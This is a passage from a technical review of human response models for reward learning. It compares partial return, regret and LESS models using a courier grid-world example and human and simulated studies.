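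*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) also criticises the logistic part, and gives an exact test of whether any set of scores can reproduce users' answers. Suppose users pick B over A 62 per cent of the time and A over C 82 per cent. The logarithms of these odds are about 0.5 and 1.5. Under the logistic model, the log odds for B over C must be their sum, 2, so users should pick B over C about 88 per cent of the time. If the real figure is different, no scores fit all three comparisons. Answers from people who attend more closely to some comparisons than to others will usually fail this test. Designers fit the model anyway, and the fitted scores can then reverse the ranking that users would give on reflection. Answers that pass the test may still misrepresent what users prefer, since a consistent bias towards familiar or concise options also passes.

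Pooling people's answers causes a related problem. If half the users always pick A and the other half always pick B, the best-fitting reward function gives the coin a value of zero, which neither group believes.

### When unlimited answers are not enough

Even if users do choose by partial return, their answers may not reveal how to act. A response model is identifiable if unlimited answers from it determine the set of optimal policies, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that partial return can fail to be identifiable in three situations.

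In the first example, the user makes no mistakes. The courier can take a safe job worth 0 or a risky one that is equally likely to earn a prize or lose 10. If the prize is 11, the risky job is worth 0.5 on average and the courier should take it, but if the prize is 9, it is worth −0.5 and the courier should refuse. The user compares one-step segments in which the courier takes the safe job, wins the risky one or loses it. They prefer winning to the safe job and the safe job to losing whichever prize is offered, so their answers are the same even though the best action changes. Answers without mistakes reveal only the order of the outcomes, while a decision under risk also depends on how far apart their rewards are.

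The problem also arises when nothing is random. Suppose the courier can finish in one step with a reward of −10, or take a longer route of two steps with equal rewards. If each of those steps has a reward of −4, the longer route is better, with a total of −8. If each has a reward of −6, it is worse, with a total of −12. In both cases, a user comparing single steps prefers either step of the longer route to the direct step, so these comparisons can't show which route is better. The paper shows how to build a similar example for segments of any fixed length.

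The second situation arises when trips can differ in length, and it affects noisy answers too. If we add 2 to the reward for every step on the courier's map, A collects 2 and B collects 4, so B still leads by 2. The difference between any two segments of equal length also stays the same, so every answer keeps its probability. But the best policy changes completely, because each ordinary step now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, and a courier that walks back and forth forever collects more than one that delivers the parcel. Adding just 0.6 would be enough to send the courier on the detour for the coin.

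With both simulated and human answers, learning with partial return did very badly in tests on grid worlds where reaching a goal ended the episode, unless the researchers corrected for this.

The third situation concerns the discount factor γ, which reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose the courier can collect 4 points now or 5 points one step later. Waiting is worth 4.5 points if γ is 0.9 but only 3.5 if γ is 0.7, so the courier should wait only in the first case. A one-step segment contains only its immediate reward, so the user's answers to comparisons of such segments are the same for any γ. One-step segments are common because the best-known systems for training language models on human preferences treat a whole response as a single step. The discount factor makes no difference to a model that responds once and stops, but it would matter if a designer used the learned reward to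 plan a long conversation.

### What noise and fixed lengths can repair

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that a user who makes Boltzmann errors can reveal more about their preferences than one who makes no errors. Such a user errs less often when the returns of two trajectories are further apart, so the error rate indicates the size of the difference. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses the same fact to learn from several experts of unknown reliability. If a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the answers determine their returns except for the unit and the zero point.

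This resolves the courier's choice of jobs, at least in principle. With β = 0.1, the user prefers the safe job to losing 73 per cent of the time. They prefer winning to the safe job 75 per cent of the time if the prize is 11, and 71 per cent if it is 9. The learner only has to determine which preference is stronger, which it can do without using β. But distinguishing 73 from 75 per cent reliably takes thousands of answers to each question. It takes even more if the user is more careful. With β = 1, the user prefers the safe job to winning about once in 60,000 answers if the prize is 11 and once in 8,000 if it is 9.

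Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors, as well as on unlimited data. If the user errs at a fixed rate of 10 per cent, both preferences come out at 90 per cent whatever the prize is, so the errors give no information about its size. The loss that Muslimani and colleagues propose also discards this information. In the limit where they prove that it tolerates noise, its best solutions are all the reward functions that order the pairs correctly, including those with prizes of 11 and 9.

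A more practical remedy is to ask the user about the gamble itself. A user who never errs would take the risky job over the safe one if the prize is 11 and refuse it if the prize is 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a user's choices between gambles over whole trajectories are noiseless, any remaining ambiguity about the reward function doesn't affect which policies are optimal in the same environment.

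The common solution to the constant-shift problem is to make every episode the same length. If each courier trip lasts 20 steps, including any time spent waiting at the destination, then adding 2 to every step adds 40 to every trip and changes no decision. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes for a different reason. The moment an episode ends can reveal information about the task. Using fixed-length episodes also let them safely shift the learned rewards to an average of zero. In a task that ends on success, the same shift could give ordinary steps positive rewards and teach a robot to delay finishing. This danger returns if a designer later uses the reward in a version of the task that ends on arrival.

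Comparing segments of different lengths also works. If the user can choose between one step and no step, then with β = 1 they pick the step 27 per cent of the time if its reward is −1 and 73 per cent if its reward is 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between segments of every length, including empty ones, determine the reward for every step that can occur, though a person may not be able to judge an empty clip sensibly. Their proof also assumes the discount factor is known, so a designer who shows only one-step segments still has to supply it.

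Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons don't determine the reward for each step, and add penalties for large rewards and sudden changes between steps. Like Ng and Russell's rule for choosing among rewards that fit a demonstration, these penalties produce a single answer without evidence that it is the right one.

The proofs show that on some tasks no number of answers would help, but they do not show that partial return fails on most tasks. Christiano and colleagues used simulated users who were noiseless, as in the first proof, and the robots still learned well. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* also proves that its own alternative, in which users judge the decisions in a segment, avoids all three problems even when users make no mistakes.

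## Choosing the trajectory with the better decisions

To judge the decisions in a segment, a user compares what the segment achieved with what was possible from where it began. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues built a response model on this comparison in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. When nothing on the map is random, they define the regret of a segment as

regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end))

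The bracketed term is the number of points the courier collects during the segment plus the most it can still collect afterwards. Regret is therefore the number of points the courier has lost the chance to collect because of its actions in the segment.

The optimal value from the courier's start is 6. Segment A collects −2 and ends where the optimal value is 8, for a total of 6, so its regret is 0. Segment B collects 0 and ends where the optimal value is 4, for a total of 4, so its regret is 2. Segment C collects −8 and ends where the optimal value is 6, for a total of −2, so its regret is 8.

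A trajectory's regret is also the sum of the regrets of its steps, because the optimal values of the cells in between cancel out. All of B's regret comes from its first step east. Once the courier is at (1,0), fetching the coin and turning back are each worth 5 points, so the second step adds no regret. All of C's regret comes from the step into the pothole.

The user tends to pick the segment with less regret and makes Boltzmann errors:

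P(user picks σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic( β × (regret of σ₂ − regret of σ₁) )

With β = 1, the user picks A over B with probability logistic(2), which is 0.88. The three response models now give these predictions:

| Response model | User picks A over B | User picks B over C |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based response (standard deviation 4) | 93% | 16% |
| Partial return (β = 1) | 12% | 99.97% |
| Regret (β = 1) | 88% | 99.8% |

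Only regret puts the good start first and the pothole last.

When both segments begin in the same state, V*(start) cancels, so the user is in effect comparing the reward each segment collects plus the value of the state where it ends. The starting value matters when the segments begin in different states, as the two halves of the courier's perfect trip do. Partial return strongly favoured the second half, but both halves have zero regret, so the regret model predicts no preference. If nothing is random, regret and partial return give identical predictions for whole trajectories that start in the same state and run to the end.

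### When luck plays a part

Suppose a bus stops at the courier's start. A ride counts as one step and subtracts 1 point. It is equally likely to drop the courier one step from the destination, where it can still collect 9 points, or ten steps away, where it can still collect 0. The bus is worth −1 + 4.5 = 3.5 on average, so walking, which is worth 6, is the better decision. But the formula above gives a lucky ride a regret of 6 − (−1 + 9) = −2, which is lower than the regret of 0 for an optimal decision, and an unlucky ride a regret of 7.

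Knox and colleagues remove the luck by comparing the outcome of each step with the average outcome of the action taken. The lucky ride turned out 4.5 points better than the bus does on average, so they add 4.5 to its regret. The unlucky ride turned out 4.5 points worse, so they subtract 4.5. Both rides now have a regret of 2.5. In general,

regret = Σₜ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ] = −Σₜ A*(sₜ, aₜ)

Q*(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterward. The optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is zero for a best action and negative for any other.

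The two formulas describe different users. With β = 1, a user who follows the first prefers the lucky bus ride to a step north 88 per cent of the time, and a user who follows the second prefers it 8 per cent of the time. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* treats the first formula as a separate model, called change in expected return, for users who judge how things turned out. Like partial return, this model ranks outcomes, so it can't always show whether a gamble is worth taking. The second formula treats winning and losing the courier's risky job as the same decision, and ranks that decision above the safe job if the prize is 11 and below it if the prize is 9.

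### Why unlimited answers reveal the best policies

Knox and colleagues prove that the general form of regret is identifiable. Their proof assumes only that the user picks the segment with less regret more than half the time and chooses evenly between segments with equal regret, so the user's errors don't have to follow a Boltzmann model.

Suppose the learner sees unlimited answers about every pair of segments of some fixed length. The reward function r̂ that minimises the cross-entropy loss then reproduces the user's answer probabilities exactly:

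P(σ₁ over σ₂ | r̂) = P(σ₁ over σ₂ | r) for every pair

The segment that the user picks more than half the time has less regret, so these probabilities rank the segments by regret. The learned rewards and the true rewards must therefore rank all segments in the same order.

No term V*(s) − Q*(s, a) can be negative, so a segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. Such a segment exists from every state because an optimal action is always available. The top-ranked segments are therefore exactly those made up of optimal actions. An action is optimal in a state if it appears there in one of these segments, and a policy is optimal if it takes only such actions. Since r̂ and r have the same top-ranked segments, they have the same optimal policies.

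On the courier's map, the two-step segments ranked highest for their decisions include going north twice from the start, but none that begin by going east from there. From (1,0), they include both turning back and fetching the coin. The learner can find the best actions from this list without knowing any rewards. The top of the partial return ranking is less useful because it holds the segments that collect the most reward, such as the last two steps to the destination, and these don't show which way to go from the start.

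Adding a constant to every reward also affects comparisons by regret, but not comparisons by partial return. If every step earns 0.6 more, fetching the coin becomes the best plan. B's regret falls to 0 and A's rises to 0.4, so the user picks B 60 per cent of the time instead of 12 per cent.

The theorem guarantees the right optimal policies only in the environment where the user gave the answers, so the learned rewards could lead to a bad plan on a different map. It also assumes that the user answers by regret.

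### What people chose on a delivery map

Knox and colleagues tested that assumption by hiring workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge a delivery van's trajectories on a 10 × 10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the trip. It lost 1 point for each step, or 2 on brick, while a coin added 1 and a roadblock subtracted 1.

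The workers first learned these rules, expressed as sums of money, and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. The researchers designed the map so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells. This made the test harder for a model that assumes people recognise optimal actions.

The researchers removed 58 of the 143 workers who scored poorly on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 who had at some point preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers. The results therefore describe people who understood the task and paid attention.

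Because the researchers knew the true rewards, they could calculate how well each model predicted the answers. They fitted a separate scale for each model and measured its loss on held-out answers. A model that gives both options an equal chance has a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. These losses correspond to average probabilities of roughly 50, 54 and 56 per cent for the answers people chose. The differences are small, but the researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which regret and partial return disagree. Any model also has a loss of at least 0.69 on an answer of "same".

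A second test supports the same conclusion. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more.

The researchers also fitted a model that could give any weight to the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state. Regret uses weights of −1, 1 and 1, and partial return uses 0, 1 and 0. The best-fitting weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, with a loss of 0.55. So people cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about what it collected, but gave where it started only about half the weight that regret does. Someone with these weights would still lean towards the second half of the courier's perfect trip, but by 1.4 points rather than the 10 under partial return. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues do, didn't improve any of the fits.

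If people answer by regret but the learner assumes they answer by partial return, it mistakes an action's advantage for its reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error.

This evidence comes from only one map, and the researchers had taught everyone its rewards. They had to do this to calculate the losses, but someone who has just practised driving to a destination may pay more attention to progress towards it than someone judging an unfamiliar robot.

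### What the learner does with the answers

Knox and colleagues tested whether better predictions led to better policies. They split the human answers into training sets of different sizes, learned a reward function from each, and scored the resulting policy on a scale where random driving gets 0 and the best driving gets 1. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model scored above 0.9 more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both always scored above 0.9, though the regret model's score was usually slightly higher. When they used the learned rewards to plan on 100 other maps, the regret model did as well as the partial return model or better.

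The researchers chose some of the pairs specifically to help partial return. With only the first 1,437 answers, partial return led to a policy that scored −12.7, far worse than random, while the regret model's policy scored 0.999. They then collected answers about pairs where only one segment reached the end of a trip, or where the two ended at different times. When they removed just the pairs with early endings, partial return's score fell back to −12.7.

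The constant-shift problem causes that collapse, so the collapse isn't evidence about how people choose. The comparison on the full set of answers is fairer to partial return, and it shows a much smaller advantage for regret.

In simulations on 100 random maps, each model learned from simulated users whose answers followed it perfectly. With three answers per map, the regret model led to near-optimal policies on 51 maps and the partial return model on 41. With 3,000 answers, regret did so on 96 maps and partial return on 91. Regret's advantage mostly disappeared when segments were 20 steps long and the users made no mistakes, presumably because longer segments show more of the outcome.

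The gap between the two models was larger when outcomes depended on chance. On ten maps where a gamble could win 1,000 points or lose 50 with equal probability, the regret model always led to near-optimal policies and the partial return model never did. These simulations show how much people's answers would reveal if they followed each model, but they don't test whether people follow either one.

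### Decisions or outcomes?

Nothing in the human study was random, so better decisions by the van always led to better outcomes. The study therefore can't show whether people would still favor a good decision that turned out badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the system asks for their preference.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* provides a little more evidence, from a map where a vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of another at random. A tunnel is therefore a good choice far from the destination and a bad one close to it. Ten people answered each of three versions of the question. One version was meant to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up, but it moved answers significantly towards judging the decisions. With so few people and such an unexpected result,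 the study doesn't settle which way people normally judge.

The same paper gives stronger evidence against partial return. In a second grid world, with a spaceship and different rewards, regret fitted the answers of ten people who had not been trained in any response model better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained to use it. Nothing in that world was random either, and Knox was again one of the researchers, so a replication by another group would be useful.

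### The cost of knowing the best value

Partial return is easy to compute because the learner only adds up its current reward estimates. Regret requires V* and Q*, which change whenever those estimates change, so computing it exactly would mean solving the whole planning problem again at every step of learning. Inverse reinforcement learning faced the same difficulty from the start.

Knox and colleagues approximate the optimal values with successor features. They prepare a set of policies in advance and work out once, for each policy π, the total features ψ that it can expect to collect from each state. The value of any prepared policy under new weights w is then a simple product, and the largest of these stands in for the optimal value:

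V*(s) ≈ max over prepared policies π of w · ψ^π(s)

For the courier, going straight to the destination collects ψ = (4, 1, 0, 0), and fetching the coin first collects ψ = (8, 1, 1, 0). If the coin is worth c, the two policies are worth 6 and 2 + c, and the approximation gives the larger value. Without any new planning, it switches policies at c = 4, which is where the best plan changes.

For the delivery map, the researchers prepared policies from 70 randomly drawn reward functions and left out any policy that was optimal for the true rewards. They also replaced the maximum with a smooth average so they could follow its gradient.

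The approximation cannot exceed the true optimal value, and it is too low if none of the prepared policies suits the current weights. Learning was also slower than with partial return, and the loss repeatedly dropped and then jumped, so the researchers kept the best result from each run. Their reward function had only six features. For a robot with a camera, choosing the features and the policies would be much harder.

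### Learning the policy without a reward function

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid calculating optimal values altogether. They consider a user whose ideal policy maximises total reward plus α times its own randomness, measured as entropy. For such a policy there is a known relationship between the optimal advantage and the probability of an action:

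A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

The regret of a segment is minus the sum of its advantages, so the response model becomes, leaving out the discount,

P(user picks σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic( α Σ log π*(a | s) in σ₁ − α Σ log π*(a | s) in σ₂ )

The learner adjusts its own policy π until this formula, with π in place of π*, fits the answers.

With α = 1, the formula compares how likely the policy is to produce each trajectory's actions. Suppose the courier's policy goes north with probability 0.9 at each of A's two steps. It goes east from the start with probability 0.1, and from there to the coin with probability 0.5. The policy then produces A's actions with probability 0.81 and B's with probability 0.05, so the user should pick A over B with probability 0.81/(0.81 + 0.05), or 94 per cent. When a user picks A, the learner makes A's actions more likely relative to B's, without estimating a reward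 or planning.

This makes regret resemble the similarity-based response, since the user picks the segment their ideal policy would be more likely to produce. But the comparison uses the probability of each action instead of the distance between positions. A good policy is unlikely to step into the pothole, however close the pothole is to the route.

Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited answers of this kind recover the optimal policy. Constant shifts don't affect this result, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. With limited answers, many policies can fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has compared. The researchers therefore give the rejected segment less weight, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

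The experiments used six simulated tasks for a robot arm, and a program generated the answers from regret. When the learner saw the robot's state directly and had one comparison for every two segments, the method beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images and equally few comparisons, it roughly matched a method that first learns a reward function, but took 10.2 hours to train instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter of the parameters. These results show that the shortcut works when users answer by regret.

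Tests with 100 or 500 real human answers per task gave mixed results. On one hopping task the method scored 109, while two rival methods that start by learning a reward scored 89 and 87. On one walking task it scored 48, while the rivals scored 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the single person who labelled the walking data followed a fixed set of rules instead of judging by regret. That may be right, but a designer can't count on users to avoid such rules.

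Later work uses the same idea. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) measures each action's probability relative to a reference policy, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* uses negative regret as the score for training language models. But a policy learned this way, like those Wilson and colleagues learn, can't make a new plan if the courier's destination moves.

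### Users who don't know the best action

The regret model assumes that users know what the best action would have been, which requires them to know how the world works. Suppose you wrongly believe that a tram runs from (2,0) to the destination. You would pick B over A even if coins meant nothing to you. A learner that correctly models the world without a tram, and assumes that you do too, can only explain your choice by inferring that the coin is worth more than 4.

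Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, raise this objection with a similar example, in which a user wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left side of a grid will reappear on the right. They propose scoring a segment by its bootstrapped return:

score = partial return + V(end)

Here V is what the user believes the final state is worth, whether or not they are right. The learner estimates V and the rewards together. It can separate your belief about the tram from your interest in the coin because the coin counts in every segment where you collect it, while the belief counts only in segments that end where you expect to catch the tram.

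Marklund and Van Roy prove that rewards learned this way express the user's real goals even when the user's beliefs are wrong. They assume that the user prefers one segment to another exactly when the user prefers the future they imagine following it, and that the user expects a segment's effects to fade in the long run. However, this approach requires learning a second unknown function from the same answers.

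In the delivery study, Knox and colleagues tried a version of this score that used the true optimal values, and the regret model led to policies at least as good. But the workers had learned how the map worked, so the study didn't test the case where bootstrapped return should help most.

Assmus and colleagues ask less of the user in SP3O, where the user only has to predict what the policy they are watching will do next. Suppose a half-trained courier would wander for ten steps after A before delivering the parcel, but would go straight there in six after B. A then scores −2 + 0 = −2 and B scores 0 + 4 = 4, so the user should pick B even though A is the better start. That answer helps improve the current policy, but it may no longer hold once the courier stops wandering.

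SP3O therefore collects new comparisons in each round. It cuts the current policy's trajectories into segments, has users compare them, and makes the actions in the better segments more likely, while limiting how much the policy can change at once. Assmus and colleagues prove that, if users accurately foresee the rest of each trajectory, comparing segments improves the policy in the same direction as learning from whole trajectories would.

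Users' foresight won't be perfect, so the length of the segments matters. If a user's estimate of the future can be wrong by up to ν, the resulting error is at most γ^(L−1)ν for segments of L steps and a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.96ν for 5-step segments and 0.61ν for 50-step segments. But longer segments allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time, which makes the estimates from those comparisons noisier. In a simulated running task, the best length increased as the evaluators watched more footage.

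In tests on three simulated robots with long episodes, SP3O with a suitable segment length beat three other methods that also don't use a reward model. With episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, the experiment's settings imply that it needed 45,000 answers per round of training, or 4.5 million over 100 rounds. A program supplied all the answers, using the rewards the robot went on to collect in place of a person's predictions.

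## How the other available options affect a choice

Similarity, partial return and regret each give a segment a score that doesn't depend on what else the user could have picked. Boltzmann choice turns these scores into probabilities, and the odds between any two options stay the same when the system adds others. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. People often violate it, particularly when some options are nearly the same.

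In this section, similarity means how close the options are to one another, whereas in the similarity-based response the user compares each trajectory with what they would have done. Two routes can be almost identical to each other and both be far from anything the user would do.

### Buses, trains and routes

Gerard Debreu pointed out the difficulty in 1960, soon after Luce published his rule. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, retell his example of a train, a yellow bus and a red bus. A traveller who doesn't care about colour might pick each option half the time when offered any two. Luce's rule must then give all three the same strength, so it predicts that the traveller will pick each a third of the time when all are available. But a second bus gives this traveller no reason to avoid the train, so one would expect them to take the train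 about half the time and each bus about a quarter. Economists call this the duplicates problem.

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in trajectories. Suppose one route passes an obstacle on the left and an equally good one passes it on the right. Boltzmann choice gives each a probability of 0.5. If we add two more equally good routes, almost identical to the one on the right, each of the four has a probability of 0.25. The probability of going left has halved, although the left route has not changed.

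The courier's map also has duplicate routes. After collecting the coin, the courier can reach the destination in six steps by seven routes that avoid the pothole, all with the same features and a return of 4. With β = 1, the model predicts that the user will choose the straight route 88 per cent of the time if the system offers it alongside one coin route, but 51 per cent of the time if the system offers it alongside all seven.

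The problem is harder to avoid with a robot arm, because its possible trajectories form a continuum. Most trajectories have many near-copies, but a path through a narrow gap between two obstacles has few.

### From attributes to LESS

Gul and colleagues solve the duplicates problem with what they call the attribute rule. It treats each option as a bundle of attributes. The user first picks an attribute, with probability proportional to its value, and then picks at random among the options that have it:

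P(option) = Σ over its attributes of (value of the attribute / total value of all attributes on offer) × (1 / number of options that have it)

Suppose the attribute "bus" has value 3 and the attribute "train" has value 2. The user picks a single bus over the train 60 per cent of the time. With three buses of different colours, they still take a bus 60 per cent of the time, so each bus gets 20 per cent and the train still gets 40 per cent. Luce's rule would cut the train's share to 2/11, or 18 per cent.

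The rule also covers options that overlap only in part. Suppose one airline flies to two destinations that a traveller likes equally, a second flies only to one of them, and a third only to the other. The traveller picks the first airline 75 per cent of the time against either rival, and 50 per cent of the time when all three are available. Luce's rule, fitted to the same pairs, would predict 60 per cent for the three-way choice.

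To apply this to trajectories, Bobu and colleagues treat a trajectory's whole list of features φ(ξ) as its only attribute, with value exp(R(ξ)). (β is left out here, which amounts to setting it to 1.) This gives

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / (sum of exp(R) over all distinct feature lists) × 1 / (number of trajectories with the same features as ξ)

The seven coin routes now count as one option. The user again goes straight 88 per cent of the time, and each coin route gets 1.7 per cent. In the obstacle example, Bobu and colleagues give the left route a probability of 1/2 and each right route 1/6.

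Real trajectories rarely have exactly the same features, so the final model replaces the count with a sum of similarities:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), φ(ξ′)) dξ′

The model is called LESS, short for "limiting errors due to similar selections". The integral measures how densely other trajectories cluster around ξ in feature space. The similarity s is a bell curve that falls as two feature lists get further apart. If the three right routes have a similarity of 1 to each other, LESS predicts that the user goes left half the time. At a similarity of 0.5 the prediction is 40 per cent, and at 0 it is 25 per cent, the same as the Boltzmann model's.

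The width of the bell curve therefore affects LESS's predictions. If it is very narrow, no two trajectories with different features count as similar, and if it is very wide, all trajectories count as similar. In both cases every trajectory has the same density, and LESS makes the same predictions as Boltzmann choice. Bobu and colleagues set the width by maximising the likelihood of a sample of trajectories under the resulting density. Taken literally, their formula would push the width towards zero, because it includes each trajectory's similarity to itself. The usual remedy is to leave that term out.

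Transport researchers use similar corrections for routes through a city. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) describes Path Size Logit, arguably the most common model of route choice, which penalises a route for sharing stretches of road with other routes. *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) models the traveller as choosing one stretch of road at a time and adds a penalty that depends on the options at each junction.

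### Near-copies and pairs

LESS makes no difference to a query with only two options, because similarity is mutual and the model divides both options' weights by the same amount. LESS matters for queries with three or more options and for demonstrations, where the user chooses from everything they could have done.

Near-copies can still distort learning from pairs if they appear in many of the questions. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding near-copies of existing options can change the rewards a standard method learns. The copies would do no harm if one set of scores could reproduce every answer probability. But when people disagree, often no set can, so the fitted scores are a compromise, and an option with many copies has more influence on it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a weighted loss that avoids this, provided that people give similar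 answers about similar options.

Some query formats can distort a learned reward more than ordinary pairwise comparisons do. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) considers rewards learned from people's choices between responses by the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The distortion is mild with ordinary pairs, but with another format, the learned reward ranked GPT-3.5's responses higher even when a large majority of people preferred GPT-4's.

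### A test with four routes

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, asks modellers to say which substitution test would distinguish their model from one that assumes independence. Such a test changes the available options and checks which of the other options are then chosen less often.

Bobu and colleagues ran an online experiment. They recruited 80 people and excluded three who failed an attention check. Participants had to pick a short route across a grid and around an obstacle in the middle. A control group saw one good route on the left, its mirror image on the right, and a bad route through the obstacle. A second group saw the same three routes plus two more good ones on the right, with the same length and number of turns.

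In the control group, 47.5 per cent went left. If the extra routes are exact duplicates, LESS predicts the same share for the second group, while Boltzmann choice predicts 23 per cent. Of the 37 people in the second group, 41 per cent went left. That share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (p = 0.4).

The evidence is weaker than it appears from those figures, because the test treats the control group's 47.5 per cent as exact when it comes from only 40 people. If we allow for that uncertainty, p for the result against Boltzmann choice is about 0.08, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also tested how closely the data confirm each prediction, and found that the true share is within about 16 percentage points of the LESS prediction and 28 points of the Boltzmann one. A similarity of 0.65 between the right routes,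 instead of 1, would have reproduced the 41 per cent, though nobody chose that value in advance. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right routes over the other two.

The study also shows that LESS needs features that don't affect the reward. All four good routes were equally short and avoided the obstacle. A similarity measure based only on length and collisions would treat the left route as another copy of the right ones, and LESS would then give each route a probability of 25 per cent. The designer has to know that people notice which side a route takes, even if they don't prefer one side to the other.

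Gul and colleagues make the same point about buses. A red bus and a yellow one aren't duplicates for a traveller who cares about colour, so only the traveller's choices can show which options are duplicates. Likewise, a user who likes the view along one of the seven coin routes wouldn't treat that route as interchangeable with the other six.

### Learning too little and too much

The response model also affects what a system learns from a demonstration. Suppose the learner knows every reward except the coin's, which is equally likely to be 2 or 8. The user can take the straight route or any of the seven coin routes, and β is 1. The table shows the odds of the two values after one demonstration.

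| The user demonstrates | Learner assumes LESS | Learner assumes Boltzmann choice |
|---|---|---|
| The straight route | 49 to 1 that the coin is worth 2 | 197 to 1 that the coin is worth 2 |
| A coin route | 8 to 1 that the coin is worth 8 | 2 to 1 that the coin is worth 8 |

If LESS describes the user correctly, the Boltzmann learner infers too much from the straight route, which has no near-copies, and too little from a coin route, which has six. Because there are so many coin routes, it predicts that 49 per cent of users will take one even if the coin is worth only 2, so it learns little when a user does. But if the coin were worth 8, it would predict that someone goes straight only about once in 400 trips, so it treats a straight demonstration as very strong evidence that the coin is worth less than that.

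One might explain this more simply by saying that Boltzmann choice gives a route in a sparse region a lower probability, so seeing it is more of a surprise. That argument fails, because Bayes' rule compares the demonstration's probability under the two hypotheses, and anything that lowers both by the same factor cancels out. For routes that fall into groups with identical features, the update is

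odds after = odds before × exp(R₁(c)) / exp(R₂(c)) × Σ n exp(R₂) / Σ n exp(R₁)

Here c is the group the user chose from, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards under the two hypotheses. The sums run over all groups. For Boltzmann choice, n is the number of routes in each group, and for LESS it is always 1. The size of the chosen group therefore matters only through the sums, as do the sizes of the other groups.

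These sums usually make the Boltzmann learner infer too much from a demonstration in a sparse region, but not always. Suppose the user can also take a ten-step coin route, the only one of its kind, and demonstrates it. The route returns 10 + 2 − 10 = 2 if the coin is worth 2 and 10 + 8 − 10 = 8 if it is worth 8. The odds that the coin is worth 8 become 7 to 1 under LESS, but only 2 to 1 under Boltzmann choice. The Boltzmann learner learns less here because a more valuable coin also makes the seven shorter coin routes more attractive, and it counts all seven as competitors.

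Bobu and colleagues compared the two learners in a simulated grid world where a robot learned whether to stay near or far from two objects. They used each response model to generate demonstrations for eight objectives, with 150 random samples per objective. As expected, the learner on average gave the true objective a higher probability when it assumed the same model that had generated the demonstrations. This result doesn't show which model fits people better.

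Some objectives were exceptions. In one case, two demonstrations came from a fairly crowded region and the rest from a sparse one. The LESS learner remained uncertain between two explanations, while the Boltzmann learner gave almost no weight to the two crowded demonstrations and picked the correct objective with confidence. Bobu and colleagues say that the Boltzmann learner could just as easily have been confidently wrong if those two had been the sparse ones instead.

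In another experiment, the learner's model left out two features, a trajectory's average horizontal and vertical position, which affected similarity but not reward. The learner still did better when it assumed the user followed LESS than when it assumed Boltzmann choice. But if a feature missing from the model makes every option look different to the user, a user who follows LESS will behave much like a Boltzmann chooser, and assuming Boltzmann choice could work better.

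### Demonstrations on a robot arm

With a real robot arm, nobody can add up the rewards of every possible trajectory, so designers use a sample, which affects how crowded each region appears. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide an arm with seven joints as it carried a coffee mug. In separate tasks, the participants had to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, or away from their own body. The researchers drew ten samples at each of five sizes (10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 trajectories) and measured how much the learner's conclusions varied between samples of the same size.

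On the laptop task, the conclusions varied less under LESS with samples of up to 100 trajectories, and about equally under both models with 300 or more. The table task showed a similar pattern. On the task of avoiding the body, the models differed significantly only at 1,000 trajectories, which the researchers took as a sign that the demonstrations for that task were more ambiguous.

When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations of the laptop task, the result reversed, and Boltzmann choice gave the steadier conclusions with the smallest samples. Their explanation is that with 12 demonstrations, at least one is likely to fall in a sparse region and dominate the Boltzmann learner's conclusions. If so, the conclusions are steady because most participants' demonstrations have little effect on them.

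A learner can also be steady without being accurate. For example, one that ignored every demonstration would produce the same result each time. The researchers couldn't check accuracy because they didn't know what rewards the participants had in mind.

### When a worse option makes a better one more popular

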